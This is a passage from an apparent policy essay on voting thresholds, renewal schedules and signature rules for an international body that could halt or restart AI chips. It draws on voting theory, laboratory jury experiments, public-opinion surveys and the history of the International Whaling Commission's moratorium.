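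The case for a supermajority also holds when voters can undo the project, provided that undoing it takes the same supermajority. For groups of at least 31, the best threshold is then between 7/11 and three-quarters. In a body of nine, this would be roughly equivalent to requiring six votes each way, and the current state would persist whenever four or five members favoured a halt. A supermajority helps because it makes decisions harder to reverse, and voters who expect a decision to last judge the project on its long-run value instead of on whether they gain now. In a very large group, the average voter gains almost nothing under a simple majority but about 0.19 under a supermajority, on a scale where the project gives each winner a benefit of 1 per period before costs.

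Messner and Polborn also let the threshold differ between the two votes, and the best combination is close to a simple majority for the first and at least 7/11 for the second. A compute body might want the opposite order, since a restart could be riskiest just after an alarm and safer once researchers have studied the problem.

### What members learn from running or halting

During a halt, researchers could investigate the danger and improve their safety methods, but they could not observe how large AI systems behaved in normal use. A high threshold for resuming could therefore keep members from getting the evidence that would persuade them to resume. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, describes this as a general drawback of favouring the status quo, and explores "adaptive diversification", trying different policies on different parts of a population and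 adjusting as results come in. A compute body could similarly restart a few data centres first, but unlike a bad reaction to a trial drug, which harms only the patient who took it, a dangerous AI system in one data centre might threaten everyone.

Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, shows why a group may be too reluctant to experiment. Members choose continuously between a safe option, which gives everyone the same payoff, and a risky one, which is good for some members and bad for others. They can learn whether they are winners or losers only by trying the risky option. Each member fears being a loser when a majority of winners imposes the risky option forever, or being a winner when the others end the experiment. Strulovici calls these the "loser trap" and "winner frustration".

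Both fears make groups give up sooner than one person would. In a numerical example, the risky option gives winners ten times as much as the safe one on average. Someone deciding alone would keep trying it until the chance of being a winner fell to 1%, while members of a very large group who were still unsure would want to stop at 10%.

Strulovici proves that no fixed threshold is best in every case. But in the basic model, the group can get the best possible result if the number of votes needed to continue the risky option rises on a schedule set in advance. If the option is good, more members should have benefited from it as time passes, so requiring more support is reasonable. A compute body could copy this by allowing a trial restart on relatively few votes and then requiring more votes for each renewal.

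The schedule suits AI less well than it suits Strulovici's model, in which all news is good and members grow more pessimistic when none arrives. With dangerous AI, the news might be a sudden disaster after months of uneventful operation. When news can be bad, Strulovici finds that groups may experiment either too long or too briefly. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) also reports that simple majority rule did better in a laboratory experiment than the rule that was best in theory for that experiment, which allowed no votes at intermediate stages.

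### When each vote sets the next starting point

If the current state has an advantage, a vote to stop the chips also changes the starting point for later votes. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) shows that this can badly distort voting. In its basic model, two players choose repeatedly between two policies, and the current policy stays in place until both agree to change it. Events shift the players' preferences over time, but one player always favours a particular policy more than the other player does.

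Each player therefore tries to keep its preferred policy as the starting point, even when the other policy would be somewhat better for now. This makes agreement less likely, so the starting point lasts longer and matters more, which makes both players even more stubborn.

Suppose the two policies are running the chips and halting them. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, both players prefer running on average, one strongly and the other barely. Their preferences conflict in 34% of periods, but they vote against each other in 77%. By the example's figures, both would prefer a halt about 16% of the time, but once the chips were running they would agree to stop them in only about 1% of votes. Players who care enough about the future may never agree at all. Dziuda and Loeper add in the 2016 published version that this can happen even if the players' preferences are almost identical.

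A rule designed to favour halts can therefore produce fewer of them. Another of their examples has three members and makes one policy easier to adopt than to abandon. If that policy is a halt, two members can stop the chips but all three must agree to restart them. If a simple majority could both stop and restart the chips, they would run 69% of the time. Requiring unanimity to restart would reduce this to 55% if members voted only on their current preferences. But if members think ahead, the chips run 99.96% of the time. A halt needs the vote of the middle member, who almost never gives it because the most cautious member could then block a restart.

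The numbers in that example produce an extreme result, but the tendency is more general. Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, find that strategic voting works against any bias in the voting rule, so biased rules have less effect than people usually assume. A treaty that made restarts very difficult might therefore discourage governments from ever voting for a halt.

Automatic expiry removes this problem. If every authorization lapses on a fixed date, each vote starts from the same default regardless of the last decision, and nobody has a starting point to defend. Dziuda and Loeper favour automatic "sunset" clauses in laws for this reason. The distortion also disappears if the same member is decisive in both directions, as under a simple majority. By the same reasoning, it should disappear in a nine-member body whenever the two thresholds add up to 10, but a separate, higher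 threshold for resuming brings it back.

A fixed default still favours one side. If both players in the two-player example had to approve every renewal, and voted according to their current preferences, the chips would run about half the time. If the default were instead to run unless both players approved a halt for that period, the chips would run 84% of the time.

Messner and Polborn see inertia as useful, whereas Dziuda and Loeper see it as harmful. Much of the difference comes from what voters in each model know about their own future. Messner and Polborn's voters don't know which side they will be on next time, so a lasting decision makes them consider everyone's likely gains and losses. The best threshold in their model moves back towards a simple majority as voters' preferences become more stable. Dziuda and Loeper's players know which way they will usually lean. A government with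 most of the world's data centres would know this too, so Dziuda and Loeper's model is a better guide to how the largest members would behave.

### Bargaining under a harsh default

Automatic expiry can also give a lot of power to whoever writes the renewal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official, the "setter", who proposes a level of public spending that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, such as zero or last year's amount. The worse the fallback is for voters, the further the setter can move the proposal from what they want.

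A similar contest could arise over how much compute may run. Suppose the decisive member wants chips to run at 40% of capacity and prefers levels closer to 40%, while the official who drafts the renewal wants 100%. If rejecting the draft would turn every chip off, the member will accept anything up to 80%, which is no further from 40% than zero is. If rejecting it would instead leave last month's level of 30% in place, the official can get at most 50%.

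An official who wanted a nearly complete halt would benefit from the same harsh default, because the member would accept 5% rather than nothing. Making expiry drastic therefore favours whichever person or government controls the draft, and does not reliably favour caution.

Rosenthal (2012) later cautioned in *The Setter Model* that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The setter's power depends on making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Members who could amend the draft or propose their own would be harder to exploit. But a draft renewal that arrived a few hours before the chips were due to stop would be close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, even if the treaty allowed amendments.

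Members might also use the deadline to threaten one another. Herrera, Macé and Núñez (2025), in *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise*, model two parties who keep negotiating until they agree. In the version with brinkmanship, each failure to agree carries a small chance of a crisis, an outcome worse than the status quo and any possible deal. The threat makes agreement more likely, but its overall effect is harmful when the parties are badly deadlocked. Even then, one party may use it to improve its bargaining position.

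For most governments, an unwanted shutdown of the world's AI chips would be such a crisis, but a government with few data centres might not mind it much and could make demands of the others. If members can extend the existing terms, as under Aarne and Petrie's rules, they can fall back on last month's terms instead of facing a shutdown, so the drafter and any member threatening to refuse both have less power. But members who want stricter terms can no longer use the deadline to press for them.

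### Accidental expiry

Chips that need regular signatures can also stop when every signer wants them to run. Suppose three bodies must each sign once a week, as in Buterin's scheme, and each delivers its signature on time in 99.9% of weeks. If their failures are independent, all three signatures arrive on time in 0.999³, or 99.7%, of weeks. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is

1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%.

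If any two of the three signatures are enough, a lapse requires two late signatures in the same week. The chance of this is about 3 in a million in a given week, or 0.016% over a year. Accidental lapses are therefore about a thousand times rarer than under a three-of-three rule, but no single body can halt the chips. Reducing the yearly risk under the three-of-three rule to 1% would require each body to be late only about once in 300 years.

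The two-of-three figure is probably too optimistic, because one event can delay several signers. If a cyberattack or network failure stopped all three once in 10,000 weeks, the yearly risk would be about 0.5%, whichever rule the chips used.

A larger body has more margin for late signatures but can lose it when members disagree. If six of nine signatures are enough and all nine members want to sign, authorization lapses only if four signatures are late in the same week, which would almost never happen. If three members refuse on principle, the other six must all sign on time every week, and the chance of an accidental halt within a year rises to 27%.

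A late signature might do little damage if the chips restarted as soon as it arrived, but a higher threshold for resuming could turn a clerical mistake into a long political halt. If resuming took eight votes out of nine, any two members could keep the chips off after an unintended lapse. The treaty could avoid this by applying the higher threshold only after members had voted for a halt, and treating a late renewal like any other.

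### Longer periods, grace periods and softer landings

Members can reduce the risk of an accidental halt by signing less often, but a deliberate halt then takes longer. The table assumes that each signer is late for one deadline in a thousand, however far apart the deadlines are.

| Design | Accidental halt within a year, 3-of-3 | Accidental halt within a year, 2-of-3 | Time for a deliberate halt to take effect |
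|---|---|---|---|
| Renew every week, valid for one week | 14% | 0.016% | Up to 1 week |
| Renew every two weeks, valid for two weeks | 7.5% | 0.008% | Up to 2 weeks |
| Renew every month, valid for one month | 3.5% | 0.004% | Up to 1 month |
| Renew every three months, valid for three months | 1.2% | 0.001% | Up to 3 months |
| Renew every week, valid for two weeks | 0.05% | Negligible | 1 to 2 weeks |

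The last row describes a grace period. Members sign every week, but each authorization lasts two weeks, so the chips stop only after two renewals in a row have failed. Compared with signing every two weeks, this makes accidental halts about 160 times rarer under the three-of-three rule. The longest wait for a deliberate halt stays the same, but the average wait rises from one week to a week and a half because a halt can never take effect within the first week. The grace period helps only if whatever delayed the first signature is over by the second deadline.

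A designer might want the grace period to apply to late signatures but not to refusals. Since a chip cannot distinguish between the two, the body would have to send it a signed order to stop. An owner who wanted to keep computing could disconnect the chips so that they never received the order. Chips could be required to check for the order regularly, but that would create another short deadline that they could miss by accident.

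The best period also depends on how fast the danger could develop. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each update sets its own lifetime, so members could sign for longer periods as the system proved reliable and for shorter ones if AI began to advance very quickly. But they could shorten only the next authorization, so if they found a serious danger one week into a three-month authorization, the chips could keep running for almost twelve more weeks.

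Staggered expiry divides the chips into groups whose authorizations end on different days. With seven groups and a signing every day, one missed deadline would stop a seventh of the chips, and everyone would know about the problem before the rest were affected. But daily signing would give the members seven times as many chances to be late. Under the three-of-three rule, there is about a 67% chance that at least one group would lapse during a year. The average loss of compute is the same as with weekly signing, but it comes in frequent small outages instead of rare total ones.

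A deliberate halt would also be gradual, with the first group stopping within a day and the last after about a week. If the groups followed national borders, one country's chips could keep running for days after a rival's had stopped, so each group would need a similar share of every country's chips. Separate authorizations would also let members renew some groups and not others, which Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures are meant to prevent.

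A partial fallback, like Aarne and Petrie's baseline of permitted uses, would let chips keep running approved models but not train new ones. This would reduce the harm from accidents and weaken threats to block a renewal. It could also justify halting on fewer votes. In the nine-member example, a fallback that preserved four-fifths of the value of compute would lower the best threshold for a halt from four votes to three.

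That calculation holds only if the restricted mode removes the danger. It might do so if the danger came from training a more powerful model. But if a running model on the list of approved uses became dangerous, the chips would keep running it after their authorization expired.

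## What experiments and surveys show

Most of the models described so far assume that members interpret their evidence correctly and can work out how the others will vote. Researchers have tested some of these models in laboratory experiments, where they pay people to vote. Other researchers have asked the public what rules an international body should follow.

### Juries in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of jury voting often replace the trial with two jars of red and blue balls, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. A computer secretly picks a jar and privately shows each member of a group one ball drawn from it. The group then votes on which jar the computer picked. The chosen jar stands for the truth, such as guilt or innocence, and each ball stands for one member's imperfect evidence.

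Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) began this line of work in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* by testing Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory. The theory predicts that some jurors under a unanimity rule will vote to convict despite evidence of innocence, so unanimous juries should convict more innocent people than majority juries.

Under unanimity, people did vote against their own evidence, the colour of their ball, and their juries decided better than they would have if everyone had followed it. But the juries also convicted fewer innocent defendants than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

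Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both results with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake would reduce their payoff only slightly. If a conviction needs every vote, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents it, whether the defendant is innocent or guilty.

In a body that controlled chips, mistakes of this kind would favour the default. If a motion to halt needed every vote, false halts would be rarer than the theory predicts and missed halts more common. If the chips stopped unless every member signed a renewal, false halts would be more common.

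### Nine voters who are right 70% of the time

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe's *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) tested a body almost identical to the nine-member example used earlier. The researchers recruited 864 students at the University of Bonn for 48 sessions of 18 people. Each session had 50 rounds, and the computer divided the students into two new groups of nine every round. In half of the sessions, each student's ball had a 70% chance of matching the jar. The two jars were equally likely, and both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty.

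The group's default choice was Red. Under unanimity, a group chose Blue only if all nine members voted for it. Bouton and colleagues compared this with a simple majority and with a majority rule that includes a veto. Under the veto rule, each member could vote for Blue, vote for Red or veto Blue, and Blue needed a majority and no vetoes. A single member could therefore block Blue under both unanimity and the veto rule, but only the veto rule let a member express doubt without blocking. (A fourth rule was the veto rule with its options relabelled.)

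The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds, after the students had had time to learn. Its last two columns come from the other half of the sessions, in which red balls were rare but gave strong evidence.

| Rule for choosing Blue | Predicted mistakes, 70% accuracy | Observed | Predicted mistakes, rare red balls | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 9.9% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 29.3% |
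| Unanimity | 34.0% | 38.3% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 9.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 13.3% |

With 70% accuracy, groups made about three times as many mistakes under unanimity as under the other two rules, and nearly all were failures to choose Blue. In a simulation based on the students' votes, groups chose Blue only about 4% of the time when five of the nine balls were blue. Since the two jars were equally likely, the overall error rate of 38% implies that groups rejected Blue in roughly three-quarters of the rounds when it was correct. The theory predicted 48%.

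The main reason was that students with red balls blocked Blue more often than the theory predicts, voting for it 53% of the time instead of 77%. About 31% of students always followed a red ball and 41% always voted against it. Bouton and colleagues suggest that some students may have voted naively while others tried to compensate for them. Under unanimity nobody can fully compensate, because a single vote against Blue blocks it.

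Suppose Blue means renewing the chips' authorization and Red means letting it lapse. If governments voted as these students did, a nine-signature rule would stop the chips in about three-quarters of the votes in which running them was safe. If Blue instead means halting the chips, the same rule would leave them running in about three-quarters of the votes in which running them was dangerous.

### A veto that members rarely use

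The veto rule did about as well as a simple majority because hardly anyone used the veto, and 91% of the students never used it in the later rounds. In *Get rid of unanimity rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) argue from theory that majority rules with a veto are better than the unanimity rules in common use, and that bodies that now require unanimity would benefit from switching.

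The veto rule would suit a compute body whose largest members refused to join without a veto. But a chip that counts signatures could not apply it in the usual way, because a doubtful member and a vetoing member would both withhold their signatures. One solution would be to give each member two keys, one for approving a renewal and one for stating no objection. The chips would then need at least five approvals and nine statements of no objection, though an absent member would still stop them.

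Even when each member rarely vetoes, the chance that someone will veto grows with the size of the group. The Bonn students vetoed 2.3% of the time with a red ball and 0.5% of the time with a blue one. If nine members vetoed independently at those rates, there would be at least one veto in about 9% of the votes in which Blue was correct. This makes little difference to a student's earnings, but at the same rate, a body that renewed authorizations every week might stop the chips by mistake four or five times a year.

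The students' task was also much easier than a government's would be. They knew how many balls of each colour were in each jar, and each saw a separate ball, so their errors were independent. After every round they learned which jar was correct. A compute body would have to guess the odds, its members would share much of their evidence, and they might never learn whether a halt had been necessary. Officials would have advisers and more time to think, but they seem unlikely to handle a unanimity rule much better than students who had practised it for 25 rounds.

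The stakes were small too. Students were paid for five of the 50 rounds, and in those rounds a correct decision earned each of them €2.25 more than a mistake. They had to accept the group's decision, and the constant reshuffling left little room for alliances or revenge. The experiment therefore tests how well a voting rule combines people's evidence, but not whether an outvoted government would obey, which is the problem that leads Maggi and Morelli to favour unanimity.

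### When one warning should be enough

In the other half of the Bonn sessions, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue, and 30% of those in the red jar were red. A red ball was therefore 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one, while a blue ball was only 1.4 times as likely to come from the blue jar. Eight blue balls together favoured the blue jar by just 16 to 1, so one red ball among nine should have been enough for the group to choose Red.

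Unanimity now worked well, because anyone who saw a red ball could block Blue. Groups were wrong 10% of the time under unanimity and 13% under the veto rule, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Under a simple majority they were wrong 29% of the time, because the few members with red balls were usually outvoted.

In a renewal vote, this corresponds to members often missing a real danger but seldom seeing one that isn't there. A rule that lets one refusal stop the chips, like Buterin's, makes sense under those conditions, but much less sense if members raise false alarms 30% of the time, as in the first set of sessions. Before choosing such a rule, a designer would want to know how often safety institutes raise false alarms. Even a 1% rate would be a problem if votes were frequent, because at least one of nine independent members would raise a false alarm in 8.6% of votes.

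The veto rule had an error rate of about 13% with both kinds of evidence, whereas simple majority and unanimity each did badly in one setting. The students seem to have worked out when a veto was appropriate. If everyone with a red ball in the second setting had voted Red without vetoing, the groups would have been wrong 45% of the time.

This is good evidence for the veto rule among members who want the same thing. Bouton and colleagues argue that adding members who want the default for private reasons would not change the comparison with unanimity, because such a member can block Blue under either rule. But it would change the comparison with a simple majority, because a government that wanted to shut down a rival's data centres could veto every renewal, whatever the evidence, and a majority could not overrule it.

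### Talking before the vote

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared groups that could talk before voting with groups that could not. It tested a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members shared the same interests and in groups whose interests conflicted.

Without discussion, outcomes under the three rules differed clearly and in the way theory predicts. Discussion made these differences much smaller and improved the groups' decisions in every setting. According to Bouton and colleagues, discussion reduced the effect of the voting rule even where theory predicts it should still matter.

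Goeree and Yariv found in experiments that letting group members talk before voting brought outcomes under different voting rules closer together, including under unanimity. Gerardi and Yariv's theorem gives reason to expect part of this, since it shows that most thresholds allow the same outcomes once members can talk, but it excludes unanimity.

Treaty drafters might therefore gain more from improving the discussion before each vote than from arguing over whether a halt should need eight votes or ten. They could require members to meet and share their test results before signing. Under many of the chip schemes, members could sign remotely each week without speaking to one another. The voting rule would then probably matter as much as it did in the silent groups.

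The main doubt is whether governments would be as candid as laboratory participants. A participant who hides evidence gains a little money at most, while a government that does so might protect an industry worth trillions of dollars or conceal a military project. Inspectors who could check members' claims might partly solve this problem, because discussion helps only if members can believe what they hear.

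### Votes that affect later votes

Every round of the Bonn experiment began with the same default, regardless of what the group had chosen in the previous round. The experiment therefore resembles periodic renewal, not a system in which the chips stay on or off until enough members vote to switch them.

To test the second kind of system, an experimenter would have to make each decision the default for the next vote in some groups and let decisions expire in similar groups. Comparing the groups would show whether people protect a favourable starting point as stubbornly as Dziuda and Loeper's model predicts.

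The jar experiments offer an indirect clue about whether people would behave this way. Under unanimity, the Bonn students voted against their own evidence less often than the theory predicts, so they were only partly strategic. If the same were true of governments, a rule that made restarts difficult might discourage halts less than Dziuda and Loeper expect. The clue is weak, because diplomats are much more familiar with protecting a starting point than with the reasoning about decisive votes that the experiments required.

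Freer and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier, did involve decisions in stages, and it too gave a reason not to rely on theory alone.

### Public views on vetoes and binding decisions

Experiments can show which rules lead groups to correct decisions, but governments and their citizens also have to accept the rules. For *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera surveyed 7,610 people online in 2019 in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States about what kind of UN they would prefer.

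One study used a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers developed to measure how much features such as price or design affect what customers buy. Each respondent chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine ways, including how votes were distributed among countries, what share of votes a decision needed, who had a veto and whether decisions were binding. The researchers compared many such choices to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a version's appeal.

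In all six countries, the least popular option was to make decisions binding only on the states that accepted them. Respondents wanted binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters as well as on peace and security, according to *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority. This is mildly encouraging for a compute body, since a halt that applied only to willing countries would achieve little. But respondents were judging the UN in general, and they might feel differently about a decision that shut down their own country's data centres.

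The Conversation's *Calls by Zelensky and Biden for UN reform are supported by people* reports that respondents in China, Russia and the United States, which hold vetoes in the UN Security Council, on average wanted their governments to keep them. Respondents in Argentina, India and Spain, which have no veto, were significantly less supportive of the current arrangement. But both groups favoured giving vetoes to other important countries.

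That compromise might be popular, but it would make a compute body worse at its job. Suppose five states could each veto a motion to halt, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a justified one. If their mistakes were independent, they would block 41% of justified halts, and ten such states would block 65%. If the veto applied to renewals instead, each additional veto holder would make false halts more likely.

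Respondents' wish for more vetoes also conflicts with their wish for a stronger UN, because a body with more vetoes makes fewer decisions. Conjoint results can hide this kind of conflict, since they show how popular each feature is on average, and a combination of popular features may not work. Good Authority's article does not report which voting threshold respondents preferred, so it does not show whether the public would favour a simple majority or two-thirds.

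There are other reasons for caution. The respondents had volunteered for survey panels, though the samples matched each country's population by age, gender and region. Some people in China and Russia may have been reluctant to criticize their governments' position. Few respondents anywhere had probably chosen between voting rules before, so their answers may be less stable than their views on familiar issues.

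### Support for a halt and support for a rule

A larger survey shows how strongly support for an international body can depend on the way it is described. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports on more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, surveyed between 2017 and 2021. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of one question, according to Democracy Without Borders. Some read only about "the establishment of a world government", while others also read that it would be democratic, that it would deal with global issues, or both.

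Majorities worldwide favoured a democratic world government focused on global issues, according to *New Oxford/Dublin research*, an article published by WFM-IGP, which campaigns for world federalism. Support varied with the wording and the country.

These answers are weak evidence about voting rules, because the question defined "democratic" as representing people worldwide, which could mean many things. Allocating votes by population would give the United States about 4% of them, compared with 72% if votes were allocated by recently added AI compute. Ghassim and colleagues found that people's views on UN reform depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence, so Americans would probably also disagree with people elsewhere about how to allocate these votes.

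Public support for slowing or stopping AI doesn't show which voting rule people would want. The tens of thousands of people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence want a ban on its development until certain conditions are met, but we can't tell from their signatures how many governments they think should have to agree before the ban begins or ends. A signatory who fears failing to halt when necessary might let any single country stop the chips, while one who fears that governments would abuse the power might require ten votes out of fifteen.

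A poll about voting rules would need careful wording, because most people would not notice how much the default matters. Someone might agree both that AI chips should run only if two-thirds of countries approve and that they should be halted only if two-thirds vote to halt them. Those answers would conflict, since the first rule makes a halt much easier. Pollsters could avoid the problem by asking directly how many countries it should take to stop the chips and how many to restart them.

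Researchers could ask people whether their own government should comply if it is outvoted on a halt to AI compute. They could tell some respondents that their country had voted for the halt and others that it had voted against, to measure how much support for complying depends on being on the winning side. The answers would be hypothetical, but they might matter in countries where a legislature has to approve the treaty. A vote to switch off American data centres would be far more controversial than the IMF reforms that the United States Congress held up for years.

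## How international bodies have voted to stop and restart

Governments have voted on international bans and inspections since the 1940s, though never on anything as large as the world's AI compute. These votes provide evidence missing from the laboratory experiments, because some of the governments that lost had an industry at stake.

### How common each rule is

Majority voting is the most common rule among intergovernmental organizations. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recorded the original voting rules of 266 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought puts the shares at around 45% for majority voting with equal votes, 35% for unanimity and 20% for weighted voting. The majority-voting group includes organizations with supermajority rules, but most in the group require only a simple majority.

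Blake and Payton found that a security purpose raises the predicted chance that an international organization has a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points. Unanimity is rarer in organizations with more founding members. About half of those with five have the rule, compared with a quarter of those with fifteen and almost none of those with more than forty. Organizations that manage a commodity, such as oil, need the largest producers to join, and are 30 percentage points more likely to weight votes. A global compute body that treated compute as a security matter and could not work without the United States and China would therefore have a reason to adopt each of the three rules: unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting.

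The dataset covers only the usual rule of each organization's highest body at its founding. A vote to halt the world's AI chips would be exceptional, and many organizations have special thresholds for their most serious decisions.

The written rule may also differ from what members do. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decisions by consensus, which Gould interprets as a move towards opacity. Payton argues that states seeking consensus still bargain in "the shadow of the vote", since everyone knows who would win a vote. *In the shadow of law or power* (2002) is harsher, calling consensus at the World Trade Organization and its predecessor "organized hypocrisy" because members are equal on paper while the powerful ones set the agenda. Signing keys would make some of this harder to hide, because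 a doubtful government can stay silent during a consensus decision but has to sign or refuse when a renewal needs its signature.

Consensus can fail when time is short. In March 2011 Turkey blocked NATO's planning for operations in Libya because it wanted the alliance to have political control, rather than a coalition in which France was prominent. The coalition was already bombing, so the campaign went on anyway. Governments that failed to agree on a compute halt would have a weaker fallback, since each could switch off only its own chips.

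Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the main systems and find all of them "controversial and unsatisfactory". They blame the difficulty of the problem more than the great powers, because a rule has to let a group act efficiently and also protect members from being exploited by the rest. Their theoretical solution is quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. This lets members who care more have more influence. They doubt that anyone will adopt it soon. A compute body would also have to decide what members pay with, because if they paid with money, rich states could outbid poor ones for a halt or a restart.

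### A moratorium that began with three-quarters of the votes

The International Whaling Commission has come closer than most bodies to voting on a worldwide halt. Its founding treaty, the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), gives each member one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but changes to the Schedule, the binding annex that sets catch limits, need a three-quarters majority.

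The first Schedule also contained a halt that needed no vote. It capped the yearly Antarctic catch at 16,000 "blue-whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Governments reported catches weekly. When the total neared the cap, the Commission or a body it had chosen would set a closing date with at least two weeks' notice, and whaling there became illegal after that date. A compute treaty could similarly set a measurable trigger in advance, so that members would debate the trigger once instead of debating every halt. But the trigger has to be set at the right level. The Commission kept its cap too high for many years while whale populations collapsed, and the right level would be harder to set for AI because the dangers of an AI system are much harder to measure than the number of whales.

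The table gives some of the Commission's later votes. Abstentions do not count towards the total.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Ban on hunting sperm whales | 14 | 6 | 4 | 70% | 75% | Failed |
| 1982 | Moratorium on commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% | 75% | Passed |
| 2006 | Non-binding declaration against the moratorium | 33 | 32 | 1 | 51% | Over 50% | Passed |
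| 2014 | Whaling quota for Greenland | 46 | 11 | 3 | 81% | 75% | Passed |
| 2018 | Non-binding declaration for the moratorium | 40 | 27 | 4 | 60% | Over 50% | Passed |
| 2018 | Japan's plan for a return to some commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% | 75% | Failed |

In the 1980 vote, Canada was the only non-whaling country to oppose the ban, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. If Canada had supported the ban, it would have passed 15 to 5, exactly the three-quarters required. An abstention would not have been enough, because 14 out of 19 is only 74%.

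The 1982 result, recorded at a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982), was almost as close. If two of the five abstainers had voted against the moratorium, it would have failed with 25 of 34 votes, or 73.5%. It would also have failed if the treaty had required three-quarters of everyone present, which would have been 28 votes. The moratorium passed partly because some governments that did not support it abstained instead of voting against it.

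The Commission's membership had also grown, from 24 at the 1980 vote to 38 by July 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982). Many of the newcomers had no whaling industry. Supporters of a ban had reached a high threshold by bringing in new members. Opponents later did the same, and critics accused Japan of using aid to win votes. Any compute body with open membership would be vulnerable to this tactic. It would be harder to use if chips checked each member's signature directly, because a new member's key would have to be added to the hardware before its vote counted.

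### Governments that opted out

Japan and the Soviet Union warned before the 1982 vote that a ban would break up the Commission. It survived, probably because the treaty does not bind a government to a change in the Schedule if that government objects within 90 days. One objection also delays the change for everyone by another 90 days and gives other governments more time to object, so no government has to stop whaling before it knows which rivals will continue.

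Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. It became binding on the other members in February 1983, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention For The Regulation*, but catch limits did not fall to zero until the 1985/86 season. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its objections in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs. Norway has used its objection to set its own catch limits for minke whales, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 2000* (2000). Iceland left the Commission and later rejoined with a reservation to the moratorium, according to the California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010).

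The treaty also lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research, on whatever terms it thinks fit. Japan used such permits to continue whaling after it withdrew its objections. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. By then Japan had begun whaling there under permits more than 25 years earlier. A compute halt would probably need an exemption for AI safety research, and this history is a good argument against letting each government decide what qualifies. MIRI's September draft leaves exemptions to a two-thirds vote of its council.

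Opt-outs did less harm to the whaling moratorium than they would do to a halt on AI. Whales can recover while Norway hunts some of them, but if the danger is that someone will build an uncontrollable system, one exempt country might be enough to build it. Chips that need a joint signature would stop their owners from opting out, but they would also remove the option that persuaded the outvoted governments to stay.

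### Forty years without a restart

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium set catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter", and committed the Commission to assessing the effects and considering other limits by 1990. Because the moratorium had no expiry date, the limit stayed at zero when members could not agree on new ones.

The Commission then added the condition that, before it lifted the moratorium, it would need a system of inspectors and observers to make sure whalers kept to their limits, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. Governments that opposed whaling had a say in designing that system but little reason to finish it. Pro-whaling governments complained in their 2006 declaration that 14 years of talks had failed to complete a scheme for managing commercial whaling. If a treaty allowed chips to restart once members had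 agreed on adequate safety measures, opponents of a restart could delay it in the same way.

The votes suggest that the three-quarters rule only partly explains why the whaling moratorium has stayed in place. In 2006, a declaration calling the moratorium "no longer necessary" passed by one vote, according to Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened*. With 65 votes cast, a binding change would have needed 49, so the threshold mattered that year, though governments might have voted differently on a binding text. By 2018, the majority supported the moratorium, and a declaration reaffirming it passed by 40 votes to 27, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). Japan's proposal the next day got 27 of 68 votes, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Day five*. It needed 51, but it would also have failed under a simple majority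 rule.

The threshold makes it hard both to add protections for whales and to remove them. A majority of members has repeatedly supported a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, an idea that dates from the 1990s, but it has never taken effect. It failed again in October 2026, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). At the same meeting, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that could have led back to commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). If all 89 current members of the Commission voted, lifting the moratorium would take 67 votes, so 23 members could block it.

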